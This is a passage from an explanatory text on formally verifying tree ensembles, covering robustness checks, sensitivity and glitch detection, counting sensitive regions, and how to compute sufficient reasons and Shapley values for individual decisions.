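This is the most encouraging evidence for exact checks on boosted models of moderate size. But the data sets had 13 to 23 features, of which only 5 to 15 could change, whereas an image has hundreds of pixels that can all change at once.

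### Why some inputs are harder than others

The number of leaves a verifier has to consider depends on ε. At ε = 0.4, applicant A can reach only one leaf in each loan tree, so there is one combination to check. At ε = 1, A's income can be anywhere from 1 to 3 and the debt from 1.5 to 3.5, so A can reach all three leaves of Tree 1 and two leaves of Tree 2. Five of the six combinations of these leaves can occur.

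Each test opens a second branch only if its threshold lies within ε of the input's value. Depth therefore matters because deep trees contain more thresholds, and some of them are likely to be close to any given input. The number of trees then multiplies the possibilities. If an image can reach just two leaves in each of 75 trees, there are up to

2^75 ≈ 3.8 × 10^22

combinations, although many can't occur.

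The number of leaf combinations that can occur depends on the features the trees share. The check is easy both when the trees share no features and when they all test the same one. If no two trees test the same feature, every combination of reachable leaves is possible, but a program can find the exact minimum score by adding up the lowest reachable output of each tree. If all the trees test only income, 1,000 trees of depth 6 have at most 63,000 thresholds, which divide the range of incomes into at most 63,001 intervals, and a program can compute the score in each one.

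The hard cases lie between these extremes, where each tree shares some features with some of the others. The verifier must then work out which of the trees' lowest outputs can occur together. The particle model, with 300 trees and only 28 features, may be an example. But its trees are also deeper than those of the two-digit model, and none of these experiments varied feature sharing alone.

Checking two applicants on the same model can also take very different amounts of work, depending on their scores. If an ensemble rejects an applicant by a wide margin, rough bounds may be enough to prove that small changes can't reverse the decision. For a score just below the cut-off, the verifier needs much tighter bounds or a counterexample. This would explain why a few images took most of VoTE's time.

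### What a timeout means

When VoTE stops after 60 seconds, it has neither proved that the image is safe nor found a change that alters the label. A lender whose check timed out this way wouldn't know whether the applicant's decision was robust or fragile.

Whether a check times out also depends on the computer. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani repeated their experiment on 32 cores with the same models, images and time limit, the number of unsolved images rose from 84 to 95 for the forest of 75 trees and from 68 to 79 for the 150 boosted trees. They suspect that the cores slowed one another down, so some checks that had barely finished within the one-minute limit now timed out.

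When a verifier runs out of time on some cases in a test set, the share of robust decisions is known only as a range. If it proves 90% of the decisions robust, finds counterexamples for 9% and runs out of time on 1%, the true share lies between 90% and 91%. Reporting 90% is safe, because verified accuracy counts only proven cases. Leaving the unsolved cases out of the calculation could overstate robustness, since they are probably the ones closest to the cut-off and may fail more often than the rest.

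When the merging method can't prove the ε a lender asked for, it may still prove a smaller one, such as $2,000 instead of $5,000. Chen and colleagues used the method on a model of 200 trees trained to resist changes of up to 0.2 in every pixel, and proved that 78% of the test digits kept their correct label under such changes. This took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the exact method. The other 22% include digits that the model gets wrong, digits that it would get wrong after such a change, and digits that are safe but that the method could not prove safe.

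## Can a property of an ensemble be proved for every possible input?

A lender could prove that 10,000 past decisions all survive small changes to the applicants' figures and still know almost nothing about the rest of the model. Suppose the ensemble has 20 features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and each proof allows changes of up to 0.1 in every feature. One proof then covers a box that is 0.2 wide in each direction, which is

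0.2^20 ≈ 10^−14

of the input space. All 10,000 boxes together cover at most about a ten-billionth of it. Realistic applicants occupy only a small part of the space, but many of next year's applicants could still fall outside the boxes.

The proof that applicant A's approval holds under changes of up to $4,000 has the same gap, because it doesn't cover applicant B, who earns $15,000 more. To rule out such cases, a verifier has to prove a global property, one that holds for every possible input.

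Some global properties concern one input at a time, such as "nobody with a debt of 2 or more gets a loan", or a rule that an aircraft collision-avoidance system must give a certain warning in certain positions. The verifier checks these the same way it checks robustness, but over a region so large that it can discard few leaves. Other properties compare inputs. To find a pair like A and B, a solver has to search for two unknown applicants at once, so it needs two copies of every variable. Both searches are NP-complete, but the second usually has far more combinations to rule out.

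### Can one feature alone change the decision?

A bank may have to show that its model doesn't treat people differently because of their age or sex. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) calls a model sensitive to a feature if two inputs that differ only in that feature get different decisions. A and B are such a pair for income. The same definition applies to age, sex, or several features that change together.

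A lender can pass this check by leaving sex out of the model, but other inputs, such as occupation, may carry some of the same information, so passing doesn't prove that the model is fair. Ahmad and colleagues note that this is only one of many competing definitions of fairness.

They also point out that some flips are more serious than others. In their example, a two-tree model recommends television shows. Changing one feature moves the score from −1.1 to 0.7 for one pair of inputs, and from 10.1 to −9.9 for another, which turns a near-certain "yes" into a near-certain "no". They therefore add a margin p. The model converts a score s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−s), and a pair counts only if one probability is at least 0.5 + p and the other is at most 0.5 − p. A's score of +1 gives 0.73 and B's score of −1 gives 0.27, so the pair counts if p is 0.15 but not if it is 0.25.

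Checking a single tree for sensitivity is fast. For ensembles, Ahmad and colleagues prove that the same check is NP-complete, even for one protected feature and trees of depth 3. They encode a 3-SAT problem as an ensemble and add a tree that makes the total negative whenever the protected feature is off. Switching the feature on can then change the decision only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

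*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the hardness result to trees with a single test. It translates the NP-complete subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target, into such an ensemble. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. The ensemble has a tree for each number, which outputs the number if its own yes-or-no feature is on and 0 if it is off. One more tree tests the protected feature and outputs −11.5 if it is off and −10.5 if it is on.

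| Numbers switched on | Score, protected feature off | Score, protected feature on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 and 8 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 and 8 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

The protected feature changes the decision only when the other numbers add up to exactly 11.

The result matters less in practice than it appears to, because subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If a lender rounds every leaf value to three decimals and the totals stay between −50 and 50, there are only 100,001 possible totals. A program can list the totals that occur by adding one feature at a time.

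### How long the sensitivity check takes

SensPB, a tool by Ahmad and colleagues, encodes the question as constraints on weighted sums of variables that are each 0 or 1. It makes two copies of the ensemble, one for each input, and requires the two inputs to agree on everything except the protected feature. It always rounds the leaf values in the direction that makes a pair easier to find, so if it finds none, this proves that none exists at the chosen margin.

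If it does find a pair, the pair may miss the margin slightly because of rounding. With 100 trees and a margin of 0.15, the two probabilities might be 0.63 and 0.37 instead of at least 0.65 and at most 0.35. A lender can run both inputs through the model to get the exact probabilities.

The table gives the time to check one feature, with a limit of an hour. "Hardened" models are trained to resist small changes to the input.

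| Model | Trees | Depth | Average time | Slowest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 6 s | 23 s |
| RNA sequences | 80 | 4 | 8 s | 13 s |
| Two handwritten digits, hardened | 50 | 6 | 15 s | 15 s |
| Random data | 200 | 6 | 16 s | 2 min |
| Competition data (ijcnn1), hardened | 60 | 8 | 5.5 min | over an hour |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 8 | 20 min | over an hour |

The models of depth 8 were much slower to check than the larger model of depth 6. Time also varied between features of the same model. On the particle data, the quickest feature took about two minutes, while at least one was still unsolved after an hour. A bank that has to check only age and sex might therefore find that both checks finish quickly or that neither does.

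Ahmad and colleagues compared SensPB with a general SMT solver and with Veritas, the search program from Devos's group. The SMT solver took 57 seconds per feature on the diabetes model and 106 on the RNA model, and timed out on every larger one. Veritas took 198 and 346 seconds on those two models. It found no pair within an hour for the digits or the particle collisions, and ran out of memory on the competition data.

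The comparison with Veritas isn't quite like for like, because Veritas searched for the largest possible difference between two scores, while SensPB only had to find a pair beyond a fixed margin. Even with only as much time as SensPB, Veritas did as well or better on most features of two of the three smallest models. SensPB's advantage is clearest on the larger models.

Varshney and colleagues returned to mixed-integer linear programming for their tool, SViM. The encoding from Kantchelian's group was slower than SensPB when they used it unchanged. They report that, with an improved encoding, SViM was about ten times faster than earlier tools and could verify ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. It also handles models with more than two classes. SensPB's times varied widely from feature to feature, so SViM may not be able to check every feature of an 800-tree model.

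### Decisions that flip and flip back

Suppose a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call this a glitch. It involves three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ in a single feature, with x in the middle. The output f(x) must be above both of the others or below both of them, and

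min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻| ≥ α.

The numerator is the smaller of the two jumps in the output, and the denominator is the distance between the outer inputs. A glitch is therefore more severe when the jumps are larger and closer together, and α sets how severe it must be to count.

In the loan example, an applicant with a debt below 2 scores +1 with an income just under 3, +4 with an income of 3.5, and +3 with an income of 4. The smaller jump is 1 and the outer incomes are slightly more than 1 apart, so this is a glitch for any α up to just under 1. It is harmless because all three applicants get the loan. But if the lender approved only scores above 3, a person earning $35,000 would get a loan while people earning $29,000 and $40,000 would not. Vikriti, the group's search tool, looks for harmful glitches like this, where the decision flips and then flips back.

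Every glitch needs two thresholds on the same feature, one on each side of x. Chandra and colleagues write that these must come from different trees, but a single tree that tests income at 3 and again at 4 can also produce a glitch. Monotonic models, whose output never falls as the feature rises, have no glitches in that feature, and some training programs can enforce monotonicity as a constraint.

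Searching for the two faults separately would turn up many cases that aren't mistakes. Any model with a cut-off treats some near-identical applicants differently, and some relationships do rise and then fall. Chandra and colleagues sampled 2,200 test cases for the hardened ijcnn1 model, and small changes altered the decision for 258 of them. In 35 of these cases, the nearby training examples had different labels, so a change of decision was to be expected. In 137, they all had the same label, and in 86 there were no nearby examples to compare. Vikriti found 34 glitches around the same 2,200 cases, in less than a second per case.

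That shortens the list to investigate, but it doesn't prove that each glitch is an error. In one of the group's examples, the training data also go down and up again.

### A glitch in a cancer model

The best evidence that glitches can be serious comes from a model of 60 trees of depth 3 that Chandra and colleagues trained with XGBoost on a public breast cancer data set. The model estimates how likely a lump is to be malignant from measurements of cell images. One measurement is the average number of concave points on the outlines of the cells, and a higher average usually means cancer is more likely. The model gave these estimates with the other 21 measurements fixed.

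| Mean concave points | Estimated likelihood of malignancy |
|---|---|
| 0.05069 | 80% |
| 0.05259 | 29% |
| 0.0539 | 71% |

The measurement rises by about 6% from the top row to the bottom one. With a cut-off of 50%, the decision changes from malignant to benign and back. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

### Where the search for glitches fails

Chandra and colleagues prove that finding glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. They again encode a 3-SAT problem, using two trees for each clause. Both trees contain the same smaller tree of depth 3, which outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Each tree first tests a control feature r. One uses the smaller tree only when r is low, and the other only when r is high. When r is in the middle, every tree outputs 0.

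If some setting makes all m clauses true, the output goes from m to 0 and back to m as r rises. If no setting does, at least one clause is always false, so the outer values are at most m − 1. Chandra and colleagues space the two thresholds on r so that a glitch of the required severity exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Vikriti uses mixed-integer linear programming with three copies of the variables, one for each input. Chandra and colleagues tested it on 15 models. For each feature, they searched for a glitch with α of at least 0.001, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per search. The table shows seven of the models, and the average times leave out searches that ran out of time.

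| Model | Trees | Depth | Features with a glitch | Features proved free of them | Out of time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 60 | 3 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 1 s |
| Heart failure | 700 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 min |
| Steel plate defects | 500 | 5 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 10 min |
| Machine failure | 302 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 13 min |
| Spam web pages, hardened | 100 | 8 | 68 | 7 | 1 | 12 min |
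| Two handwritten digits | 1,000 | 4 | 249 | 106 | 2 | 4 min |
| The same digits, hardened | 1,000 | 5 | 254 | 100 | 21 | 37 min |

All 15 models had at least one glitch. Only 24 of about 1,060 searches ran out of time, and 21 of those were on the hardened digit model. Checking every feature of that model would take about ten days if the searches ran one after another. A lender's model with 20 features would need far fewer searches.

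Chandra and colleagues write that Vikriti can handle up to 1,000 trees, depth 8 and hundreds of features in most cases. In their experiments, however, the models with 1,000 trees had a depth of 4 or 5, and the models of depth 8 had between 60 and 302 trees. The experiments therefore don't show that Vikriti can check 1,000 trees of depth 8.

Finding the most severe glitch in a whole model was harder, and the search ran out of time on five of the 15 models, including the breast cancer model with its 60 small trees. The heart failure model has more than ten times as many trees, but its search finished in about an hour, probably because it has only three features. When the solver runs out of time, it usually still returns the worst glitch it has found, which the reviewer can look into without knowing whether there are worse ones. Chandra and colleagues also tried an SMT solver, which timed out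 on every feature of ten of the models.

### How much of the input space is affected?

Finding A and B proves that the loan model is sensitive to income, but it doesn't show whether this affects a few odd combinations of income and debt or a third of all combinations. Naik, Garg and colleagues try to measure this by counting in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026).

The thresholds in an ensemble cut each feature into segments, and each combination of segments is a region where the score is constant. The loan model has three segments for income and three for debt, which makes nine regions. For a debt between 2 and 3, the scores are +1, −1 and −2 as income rises, so a change in income alone can alter the decision in all three regions. This isn't possible in the other six, so by this count the model is sensitive to income in a third of its regions.

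Naik and colleagues define sensitivity slightly differently. They call a region sensitive if changing only the protected feature, by no more than a set number of thresholds, changes the score by more than a chosen gap. In most of their experiments the gap is 2 and the feature may cross one threshold. With these settings, four regions of the loan model are sensitive. Two have a debt below 2 and scores of +1 and +4, so everyone in them gets a loan. The other two have a debt of 3 or more and scores of −5 and −2, so everyone in them is refused. The regions of A and B don't count, because their scores differ by exactly 2. A reviewer who cares about decisions would therefore have to choose the gap carefully, or also require that the scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

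Counting is harder than finding one example, because the program can't stop at the first. XCount, the group's tool, takes pairs of segments of the protected feature and fixes the feature to each segment in turn. This makes many branches unreachable, so the trees get smaller. XCount converts them into decision diagrams, which store identical parts only once, and subtracts the diagrams for one segment from those for the other. The result gives the change in the score for every combination of the other features. The same region can appear in several pairs, so XCount uses random samples to estimate the number of different regions.

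In the experiments, the estimate was guaranteed to be within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%. Naik and colleagues give the example of a regulator that allows a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. If XCount estimates 0.8%, the true figure is at most about 0.89% and the model passes. An estimate of 0.95% is inconclusive, because the true figure could be nearly 1.06%. The lender could then run XCount again with a smaller error tolerance, which takes more samples.

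But 1% of the regions may not contain 1% of the applicants. One region could contain half of a bank's applicants while thousands of others contain nobody. A regulator would probably care more about the number of people affected, so would need to weight each region by how many applicants fall into it.

Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten data sets, with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. Each problem had a limit of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. XCount solved 1,552 problems (49%), and the best general-purpose counter solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems when the ensemble had more than 400 thresholds, and 60 full trees of depth 3 can have 420. About 99% of the estimates were within 10% of the exact count, but Naik and colleagues could check this only on problems that an exact counter also solved, which were probably the easier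 ones.

So counting currently works only on much smaller ensembles than searching for a single pair does. For a lender with a 500-tree model, counting may take too long, leaving only a search that finds one pair or proves that there is none.

A reviewer can show a pair like A and B to someone who knows the subject, as Chandra's group did with the oncologists. A proof that no such pair exists covers every possible applicant, but only at the chosen margin.

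Counting sensitive regions is most useful for comparing models. Naik and colleagues trained models to predict income from census records, with increasing penalties on large leaf values. As the penalty increased, accuracy stayed at about 86% while the number of sensitive regions tended to fall. Searching for a single pair might have found one in every model, so it might not have shown this difference.

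### Counterexamples that don't resemble any real case

A solver that searches the whole input space can return inputs that nobody would encounter. Varshney and colleagues show two images that differ only in the pixels they had allowed to change. The model classifies one as a 3 and the other as an 8, but both are shapeless blobs. They consider this weak evidence against the model, since neither image is likely to occur. They contrast it with a pair in which both images look like a handwritten 3, but changing 20 pixels made the model confidently classify one as an 8.

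The breast cancer glitch has the same problem, because no patient could have exactly the measurements it contains. The solver set the standard error of the cell radius to −0.6, and a standard error can't be negative. It also set the "worst" cell area, which in this data set is the average of the three largest values, to 653.59, below the mean area of 698.8.

The glitch could still affect real patients, because the solver returns only one point from a region where every input gets the same score. The model learned its thresholds from real patients, whose standard errors are all positive, so a small positive value would probably give the same three estimates. The thresholds also determine whether the region contains possible values for the two areas. Someone who knows the data could check this, or add the missing facts as constraints and run the solver again.

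SViM has two ways of staying closer to real cases. The first scores each feature's value by how common it is in the data, multiplies the scores for each pair, and makes the solver prefer pairs with a high result. This treats the features as independent, so it could rate a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience as plausible if both values are common on their own. The solver still searches the whole input space, so if it finds no pair, the lender has a proof for all of it. The second way leaves out the parts of the space that contain little data, so the proof doesn't cover them.

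How much the sparse regions matter depends on where the inputs come from. A hospital that takes measurements from a machine will rarely see an impossible combination of values. An online lender may receive whatever people type into a form, and a fraudster could look for a combination that gets approved, however odd. Ahmad and colleagues warn that models are prone to such attacks when sensitive to a very small set of features.

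Ordinary applicants can also fall in regions with little data, for example when a bank starts lending in a new country. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data was too sparse, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, a search that stays close to the old data would miss many of the glitches that affect the new customers.

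## Can the reason for a single decision be found?

In a single tree, the path to the leaf gives a reason for the decision, but some tests on that path may have made no difference. A small tree in Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence predicts whether someone will read or skip an online post. It tests the post's length, then whether the post starts a new thread or follows up an old one, and then whether the reader knows the author.

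| Path | Prediction | Conditions that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Skips | Long |
| Short, new thread | Reads | Short, new thread |
| Short, follow-up, known author | Reads | Short, known author |
| Short, follow-up, unknown author | Skips | Follow-up, unknown author |

The tree predicts "reads" for a short post by a known author whether or not it starts a thread, so the thread test is redundant. On the last path, the length test is redundant because the tree also predicts that the user will skip a long post. So two of the four paths contain a test that a reader could ignore.

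A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. For an input v, a decision function f and a set of features S, it requires that

f(x) = f(v) for every input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all features i in S.

A sufficient reason is irreducible if removing any feature from it would make it insufficient. For the third prediction, "short, follow-up, known author" is a sufficient reason, and "short, known author" is an irreducible one.

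### How much of a path is redundant

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that the path a tree takes to a decision can be longer than the reason for that decision by any factor. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning flags. Whichever flag a tree tests first, applicants without it must still be checked for the other nine. A tree that follows the rule exactly therefore has a path on which nine tests find nothing and the tenth finds a flag. The reason for that refusal is a single flag. Reordering the tests would only change which applicants get the long path.

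The same happens with the rule that needed a tree of depth 20 because it offered ten alternatives of two conditions each. An applicant who meets only the first condition of each of the first nine alternatives, and both conditions of the tenth, goes through 20 tests, although the last two are enough to settle the decision. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) prove this for rules of that form and measure the redundancy in trees trained on public data. They used Interpretable AI, a commercial program, limited to depth 6, and ITI, an older program with no depth limit. The table shows five of their data sets.

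| Data | Interpretable AI: paths | Redundant | ITI: depth | ITI: paths | Redundant | Share of possible inputs on redundant ITI paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 42 | 33% | 17 | 255 | 75% | 91% |
| Bank customers | 57 | 5% | 19 | 734 | 69% | 64% |
| Spam e-mail | 32 | 37% | 15 | 72 | 76% | 98% |
| Chess endgames | 25 | 80% | 13 | 34 | 79% | 43% |
| Letter recognition | 64 | 1% | 46 | 2,429 | 6% | 7% |

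On average, 32.1% of the paths in the shallower trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees had at least one redundant feature. Depth doesn't fully explain the redundancy, since the deepest tree in the table, the one for letter recognition, has the least of the ITI trees. This is probably because letter recognition has 26 possible outputs, so neighbouring leaves usually give different letters and most tests are needed.

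Better training doesn't remove the redundancy. Rudin recommends searching for the tree that best balances accuracy against the number of leaves. Izza and colleagues examined four published trees from programs that do this, and between 55% and 75% of the paths in each had redundant features. One of these trees, which classifies tic-tac-toe positions, has only eight leaves. One of its paths tests five squares, but an X in each of the two right-hand corners is enough to determine the prediction. Izza and colleagues also examined 24 example trees from textbooks and papers, and every one had at least one path with redundant features.

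A redundant path is still a correct reason, and in small trees the redundancy arguably matters little. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, objects that anyone who accepts redundancy might as well list every feature as the explanation. That goes too far for the tree about online posts, where the extra test takes a reader a few seconds, but it is a fair point about deep trees. In an ITI tree of depth 48 for thyroid disease, a path of 40 tests came down to five or six features. In a tree with 9,969 nodes, a path of 42 tests came down to between 10 and 14. Part of the reduction comes from combining repeated tests on the same feature, but a doctor who gets the full path still has to work out which five or six measurements to look at.

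### Removing the redundant tests

A program can shorten a path by testing whether each feature can be removed, one at a time. It lets the feature take any value, keeps the other conditions on the path, and searches the tree for a leaf with a different output that can now be reached. If it finds one, it keeps the feature; otherwise it drops the feature for good.

For the short follow-up post by a known author, the program first lets the length vary. A long post would lead to "skips", so the program keeps the length condition. It then lets the thread vary and drops that condition, since both new threads and follow-ups lead to "reads". Last, it lets the author vary. A follow-up by an unknown author leads to "skips", so the program keeps the author condition.

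Checking each feature on the path takes at most one pass through the tree. A full tree of depth 20 needs up to 20 passes over 2,097,151 nodes, about 42 million visits, which a computer can make in under a second. Izza and colleagues report an average of 0.06 seconds to remove the redundancy from a whole tree built by Interpretable AI, and 0.29 seconds for an ITI tree. The longest took 5.4 seconds.

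The result keeps the conditions from the path, such as "debt below 2", rather than the applicant's exact value, such as "debt of 1". These explanations cover more cases, and Izza and colleagues argue that they also tell people more. For example, an applicant who learns that a debt below $20,000 was decisive knows how much more she could have borrowed.

One decision can have several irreducible reasons, and some may not appear on the path. Suppose the post is a long follow-up by an unknown author. The path contains only the condition "long", but "follow-up, unknown author" is also a sufficient reason, because the tree predicts "skips" for such a post at any length. Shortening the post would therefore not change the prediction.

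A program can find all the reasons by listing what each leaf with a different output requires. One "reads" leaf requires a short post in a new thread, and the other requires a short follow-up by a known author. The long post fails to match the first leaf in length and thread, and the second in length and author. A reason must rule out both leaves, so it needs at least one feature from each pair. Length alone is enough, and so are thread and author together. The same lists show what would have to change for a different prediction, which is often what a rejected applicant wants to know.

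Finding the shortest reason is much harder. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that it is NP-hard even for a single tree. The museum puzzle that Mišić used for ensembles, where every corridor needs a guard in at least one of the two rooms it connects, shows why. Suppose a tree has a branch for each corridor, entered only when that corridor's switch is on. The branch tests the two rooms and outputs "alarm" if neither has a guard. An input with every switch off and a guard in every room gets the output "no alarm". A reason for this output must rule out every alarm, so for each corridor it must include the switch or one of the two guards. Including a guard is never worse than including a switch, because one guard may cover several corridors. The shortest reason is therefore as long as the smallest set of guards that covers every corridor.

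Few people need the shortest reason. On the 42-test path, the irreducible reasons ranged from 10 to 14 features, so a program that stops at the first one it finds might list four more features than the shortest reason.

### Reasons in the sum of two trees

Suppose applicant C has an income of 3.5 and a debt of 1. The two loan trees add up to +4, so C gets the loan. C's paths test income and debt in both trees, but a debt of 1 is a sufficient reason for the approval on its own, because the total is then positive at every income. It is +1 for an income below 3, +4 for an income from 3 to below 4, and +3 for an income of 4 or more.

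Knowing this requires a proof that covers every possible income, including incomes that lead to leaves C never reached. A verifier can do this by fixing the debt at 1, letting the income vary, and looking for a refusal. With a verifier, the procedure for single trees also works for ensembles. It starts with all the applicant's features fixed, frees them one at a time, and fixes a feature again only if the verifier finds a counterexample without it. A model with 20 features therefore needs 20 checks for one explanation, however many trees it has.

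For A, with an income of 2 and a debt of 2.5, the procedure can't drop either feature, because changing either value alone to 3.5 leads to a refusal. One can then widen both conditions as far as possible without changing the decision. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, calls the results inflated explanations.

| Applicant | Decision | Widened reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | Approved | Income below 3, debt below 3 |
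| B | Refused | Income 3 or more, debt 2 or more |
| C | Approved | Debt below 2 |

A loan officer who reads that A got the loan because of an income below $30,000 would know something is wrong with the model. B's exact values would make this much less obvious. So a reason for one decision can help someone review the model, but only if they happen to ask about the right applicant.

### Few large trees or many small ones

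The ensembles built from logic puzzles in the proof of NP-completeness also show that reasons are hard to find. Such an ensemble refuses any input that breaks a clause of its puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the ensemble refuses every input, so no feature matters and the irreducible reason for the refusal is empty. If the puzzle has a solution, the ensemble approves some input, so any reason for the refusal must contain at least one feature. A fast method for finding irreducible reasons would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

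At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Bassan and colleagues presented work on how the difficulty of several kinds of explanation depends on the number and size of the trees. Ensembles stay hard to explain even if every tree has a constant size, but the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed. The table applies these results to five questions about one decision. "Fast" means the time grows as a fixed power of the size of the trees.

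| Question | One tree | A fixed number of trees | Any number of small trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features form a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | NP-hard |
| What is an irreducible reason? | Fast | Fast | NP-hard |
| What is the shortest reason? | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| What is the smallest number of features whose change alters the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-hard |
| With these features fixed, what share of inputs gets the same decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-hard |

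The results in the middle column come from merging K trees of n leaves each into one tree of at most n^K leaves, then applying the methods for a single tree. Four trees of 64 leaves give up to 17 million combinations, which a computer can handle, but ten such trees give up to about 10^18, which is too many if most of them occur. In practice, "a fixed number of trees" therefore means three or four, unless the trees share so many features that few combinations occur.

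Bassan and colleagues advise that an ensemble of fewer, deeper trees is easier to explain than one of many small trees. A person can also trace a single decision more easily, because three trees of depth 20 take at most 60 tests, while a thousand trees of depth 6 take up to 6,000. Reviewing the whole model is still hard. Three full trees of depth 20 have about 3.1 million leaves, and the readers in Piltaver's study already had trouble finding unusual branches in trees with 11 leaves. Using only three trees would also give up much of the accuracy that comes from averaging, which is the main reason for growing a forest.

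Models made of many depth-one trees are an exception to the advice, because their score splits into one curve per feature. If the features can vary independently, the shortest reason is easy to find. Suppose a loan applicant has a score of +3, and changing a feature to its worst value would lower the score by 4 for income, 2 for debt and 1 for age. If no feature is fixed, the score could fall to −4. Fixing income at its current value raises this minimum to 0, and fixing debt as well raises it to +2, which guarantees the loan. Fixing features in order of their possible drop, largest first, until the decision is guaranteed always gives a shortest reason. In this respect, a thousand depth-one trees can be easier to explain than one deep tree.

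### Solvers that look for reasons

Existing explainers for larger ensembles pass each check to a general solver. For random forests that take a majority vote, Marques-Silva describes encodings in propositional logic, where every variable is true or false. The variables represent the tests and the votes, and the formula is true only if the applicant's fixed values hold and a majority of trees vote for another class. A SAT solver either finds a way to make the formula true or proves that there is none. If there is none, the fixed values are a sufficient reason for the decision.

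Boosted trees add up leaf values that differ from leaf to leaf, so counting votes isn't enough to explain their decisions. The first explainers for them used SMT solvers. Later ones used MaxSAT, which gives each condition a weight and finds the solution with the largest total. This suits a sum of leaf values because the solver can find the highest score another class could reach. If that score doesn't exceed the score of the applicant's class, the reason holds.

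Marques-Silva calls these methods efficient in practice, despite the worst-case results. The exact program that Hossain and colleagues ran on refusals gives a rough idea of the time. It took 0.9 to 4.1 seconds per person, with 13 to 23 features. If one check takes about as long and each feature needs one check, an explanation would take between 12 seconds and a minute and a half. A real explainer may be slower, because it lets the free features take any value, while Hossain's program limited the total change. It may also be faster, because a solver can reuse results from one check in the next. Either way, a bank could do this for every customer who complains, but it might not want to do it for a million routine decisions.

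Alternatively, a program can do the hard work once by compiling the ensemble into another representation, such as a decision diagram or a logical circuit, that makes each explanation fast to compute. For the two loan trees, the seven boxes of the merged tree would serve as this representation. Marques-Silva writes that the size and complexity of the models remain a major drawback of compilation. XCount, which also relies on decision diagrams, solved only about half of its problems with at most 100 trees.

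Even a fast explainer can return a reason too long to be useful. A guarantee for every possible input is demanding, and one strange combination of values is enough to force another feature onto the list. Marques-Silva describes two ways to relax it:

- One can rule out inputs that never occur. If the lender never considers anyone with a debt of 3 or more, applicant A's income becomes a sufficient reason on its own.
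- One can accept a reason that holds with a high enough probability. If the nine combinations of income and debt ranges are equally likely, B's debt alone leads to a refusal two times out of three.

The explanation then depends on what someone assumed about the applicants, and a wrong assumption can make it false for real people.

### Explanations from samples

Many widely used explanation tools change the input many times, record the outputs and summarise the pattern, without looking inside the model. One of them, Anchors, returns a rule that is supposed to keep the decision the same when the other features change. Marques-Silva reports a test of such rules for boosted trees, in which a logic-based explainer checked whether each rule was a sufficient reason for the decision.

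| Data | Not sufficient | Sufficient, but with redundant features | Sufficient and irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| COMPAS recidivism scores | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| German credit | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

These results make the rules look worse than they are, because the check treated all inputs as possible and failed a rule for a single counterexample among billions. Later work that accounted for likely constraints between features found fewer failures on average. But a customer who reads that "changes to the other features do not matter" would reasonably take this to hold without exception, and on four of the five data sets it usually did not. The rules for the lending data were nearly all correct, but nobody could have known that from the rules alone.

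### Shapley values

The most popular explanations of tree ensembles give each feature a number, its share of the credit or blame for the output, rather than picking out a set of features. The numbers are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a game among its players. The program SHAP made them popular in machine learning.

Let v(S) be the average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary. With m features, the Shapley value of feature i is

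φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The second bracket is the change in the average when one learns the value of feature i after those in S. The first bracket weights these changes so that every order of learning the features counts equally. With two features there are two orders, income first or debt first, and φ is the mean of the two changes.

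The table shows this calculation for applicant B, who has an income of 3.5 and a debt of 2.5. The calculation assumes that the loan model's three income ranges are equally likely, as are its three debt ranges, and that income and debt are independent.

| What is known about B | Average of Tree 1 | Average of Tree 2 | Average of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.22 | +0.78 | −0.44 |
| Income | −1.33 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
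| Debt | −2.33 | +1.67 | −0.67 |
| Income and debt | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| **Shapley value of income** | −0.39 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| **Shapley value of debt** | −1.39 | +1.11 | −0.28 |

In the last column, learning B's income changes the average by −0.22 if it comes first and by −0.33 if it comes second, for a mean of −0.28. The two Shapley values add up to −0.56, the difference between B's score and the average score.

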